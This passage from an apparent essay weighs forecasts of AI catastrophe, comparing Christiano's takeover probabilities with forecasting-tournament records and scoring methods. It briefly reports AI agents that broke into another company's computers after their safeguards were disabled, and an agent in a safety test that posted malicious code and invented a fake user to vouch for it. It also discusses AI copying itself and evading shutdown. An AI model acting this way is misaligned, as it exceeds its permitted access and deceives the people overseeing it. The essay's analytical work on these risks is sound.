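Yudkowsky's record is weak evidence of how reliable Coxon and Hubinger are, and they should be judged on their own forecasts. His record would be relevant if they had simply adopted his estimate, and Marcus does presume that Coxon's reasoning is similar. But Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10 percent" is far from Yudkowsky's virtual certainty.

Ball notes that the September claims were not new, mentioning earlier warnings from Bostrom's 2014 book and the physicist Stephen Hawking. He gives no predicted date for either warning, so neither counts as a missed date or as proof that its author got the timing right.

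The systems have changed too. A warning in 2014 was about machines that nobody knew how to build, but by 2026 people could point to agents that had broken into another company's computers. Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames the people involved. She says OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and inadvertently left the agents a route to the internet, and that its staff could have switched them off at any time if they had been paying attention. She may well be right about who was to blame, but the agents still did something nobody had asked for, and a company running a great many agents would find it hard to pay attention to them all.

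In a 2023 forum note, a writer who sympathised with the warnings foresaw a backlash. The writer thought AI capable of threatening human survival was probably more than ten years away, and feared that campaigners had won too much attention too soon. By 2028 the alarm of 2023 might look silly, which would embarrass the politicians who had supported it and make them harder to persuade again just as the risk became acute. The writer advised campaigners to say openly that nobody knew when such AI would arrive and that it could well be more than a decade away.

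Some readers doubted this. One expected AI to do such impressive things by 2033 that few people would speak of crying wolf. The author accepted this as a strong counterargument. Another reader replied that if AI was useful and seemed harmless, the public would conclude that the warnings had been false alarms.

So far the doubters look closer to being right. Jones's article is the predicted backlash, including the comparison to the boy who cried wolf, but it appeared alongside a surge of public concern. Hubinger's post had 37 million views. People seem to judge the danger partly by what AI can do now, and a missed date matters less to them when the technology is visibly advancing.

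### The sceptics' own record

People who doubt the danger have also made forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were specialists in various fields and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had known answers by 2025. These are the probabilities that the two groups gave to what AI went on to achieve, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

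| Achievement | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and specialists both badly underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. On the Olympiad question, the logarithmic penalty is 3.8 for the superforecasters' forecast and 2.5 for the specialists'. Todd found the same order over the 18 months to October 2026, with superforecasters and the general public furthest behind.

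The specialists' better forecasts on AI do not by themselves mean that specialists should also be believed about catastrophe. Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, because specialists did worse on some other subjects. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Specialists also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of 60, compared with a factor of 32 for superforecasters. Perhaps the specialists did better on AI partly because they expect more from new technology in general, and AI happened to be the technology that met high expectations.

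The institute also found almost no correlation between how accurate people's short-run forecasts were and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

This undercuts critics who dismiss Hubinger on the grounds that AI insiders are bad at forecasting, as well as Hubinger's supporters who dismiss the superforecasters for failing to foresee the Olympiad result. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance, and specialists gave it 9 percent.

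### Eight weeks of argument

In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk listed in Tetlock's CV, researchers tried to find out whether arguments could settle the matter if records don't. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who reported the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

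The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 percent at the start to 20 percent at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they stayed so far apart.

They also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group will find that AI has developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics worry more, because they distrust long theoretical arguments but respond to demonstrations, and its absence would make the worried group worry less. Yet according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, they expected the answer to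 close only about 5 percent of the gap. The other good questions tended to matter to only one side. The worried group wanted to know how alignment research would go, while the sceptics wanted to know whether AI would help create lethal technologies or try to gain power.

A single discovery can leave a sceptic and a worried person further apart, even if they agree on how strong the evidence is. Suppose METR finds something that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12 percent should move to 1.2 percent, and a worried person who puts it at 20 percent should move to 71 percent. Both have multiplied their odds by ten, but the gap between their estimates has grown from 20 percentage points to 70.

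Evidence about economic effects and progress in most AI capabilities would have done little to change either group's view of the risk. This helps explain why the sceptics could be surprised by AI's test scores without changing their view, since they had never thought the danger depended on those scores. The July 2026 break-in is closer to the evidence they asked for, although breaking into a website isn't the same as an AI copying itself or avoiding shutdown.

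Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that AI will outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group saw a 40 percent chance that AI would cause some very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the sceptics saw a 30 percent chance. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

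A commenter on the results argued that if a case fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. This deserves some weight, but superforecasters earned those records on short-term questions and have since done badly on AI. The sample was also small, and the worried participants came through the project's funder and its social circle.

### Newer estimates

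Estimates still differ in more recent surveys. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. They gave it 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. In September, the institute put similar questions to four leading AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that their median answer was 0.47 percent by 2030 and 6 percent by 2050.

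Another survey seems to contradict this, but it set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a wave of computer crime could qualify without killing anyone.

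It isn't clear how far to trust the AI models on a question as unusual as the end of civilisation. They now match the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still have to learn how quickly this skill declines on less ordinary ones.

### Paul Christiano's three years

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave the most prominent warning since Coxon's. He said in a Toronto lecture that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September.

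A warning of "high risk" can't be scored, but Christiano has also given numbers. Some are in a footnote to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), and others are in the Toronto lectures and an interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

| When | Event | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year | None | 4% |
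| 9 September | The same | 3 years | None | 15% |
| Toronto, November | AI takeover | 3 years | None | "High risk" |
| Toronto, November | AI takeover | 3 years | Fastest possible development | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Toronto, November | AI leaves people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally | 1 year | None | "Maybe 20 percent" |
| Interview, 16 November | AI takeover | 1 year | None | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
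| Interview, 16 November | Superintelligence | 1 year | No slowing down | "Maybe a 1/3 chance" |

These statements are compatible because they concern different events under different conditions, but a hurried reader can easily confuse them. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) opens by applying the coin flip to "the next year or so", although Christiano had said three years. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) turns Christiano's comparison, "more like" 10 percent than 1, into a figure of about 10 percent. By ratio, even 4 percent is closer to 10 than to 1, so it's hard to tell how far his estimate had moved since September. He had certainly become more worried, and he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month.

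His 15 percent is 50 times the expert panel's 0.3 percent by 2030. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since AI could take over without killing a tenth of humanity. If, for illustration, half of all takeovers killed that many people, his estimate would imply a 7.5 percent chance of such a death toll, still 25 times the panel's figure. The experts answered before the Hugging Face break-in and the autumn's rapid progress, and some may have changed their minds since.

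The case against Christiano differs from the one against Yudkowsky because Christiano calls his numbers subjective, says they don't come from a model, and has published them in advance. He also wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which would take months at least. That request would be odd if his warnings were meant to advertise the industry. But others would still need four more things to grade his forecasts in November 2029.

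In Toronto he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. The definition clearly covers extreme cases, but it is less clear whether it covers a government that willingly hands its decisions to AI and later finds that it can't take them back. A stricter test that outsiders could apply might be whether AI systems keep running for 90 days after the authorities try to shut them down, though this would miss a takeover in which nobody tries to.

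The table below gives a probability for each year, with and without a slowdown. The two totals, 50 and 15 percent, come from his coin flip and his September estimate, and all the other numbers are invented.

| Takeover happens | If development continues at full speed | If it slows |
|---|---|---|
| By November 2027 | 20% | 4% |
| In the second year | 18% | 6% |
| In the third year | 12% | 5% |
| Not by November 2029 | 50% | 85% |

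If three years pass without the predicted event, the logarithmic penalty is 0.69 in the first column and 0.16 in the second. He would therefore have to define "slowing down" beforehand, for instance as the leading companies stopping work on training algorithms for at least six months. Otherwise he could choose the column with the lower penalty afterwards.

Forecasts of this risk can be scored only if people survive, and in that case anyone who put the risk near zero will score better than Christiano. Most of the useful evidence therefore has to come from smaller events. He said the field had already seen "roughly the things we might expect to see" shortly before a disaster. His examples included an AI agent that, during a safety test, posted malicious code on a public site and invented a second user to vouch for it (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Such incidents would be better evidence if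 he had listed them in advance.

He has one good indicator already, the one-in-three chance of superintelligence by November 2027 if nobody slows down. The METR question from the adversarial collaboration could be another, since sceptics have said that it would move them, although some may want a different judge because METR grew out of the research centre that Christiano heads. Suppose an indicator has a 60 percent chance of appearing by the end of 2027 if a takeover is coming by 2029, and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. Someone who starts at 15 percent should rise to 35 if it appears and fall to 8 if it doesn't. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

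With Tetlock's scorecards, rivals commit before a study begins to what they would conclude from its results, and a single forecaster can do the same. Suppose Christiano thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will take over at some point, including a 15 percent chance that it happens in the three years ending in November 2029. If no takeover happens in those years, his overall estimate should fall to 41 percent. If he had put the chance for those years at 30 percent, it should fall to 29 percent. If he still says 50 percent in November 2029, he will need to identify something that has made AI look more dangerous in the meantime.
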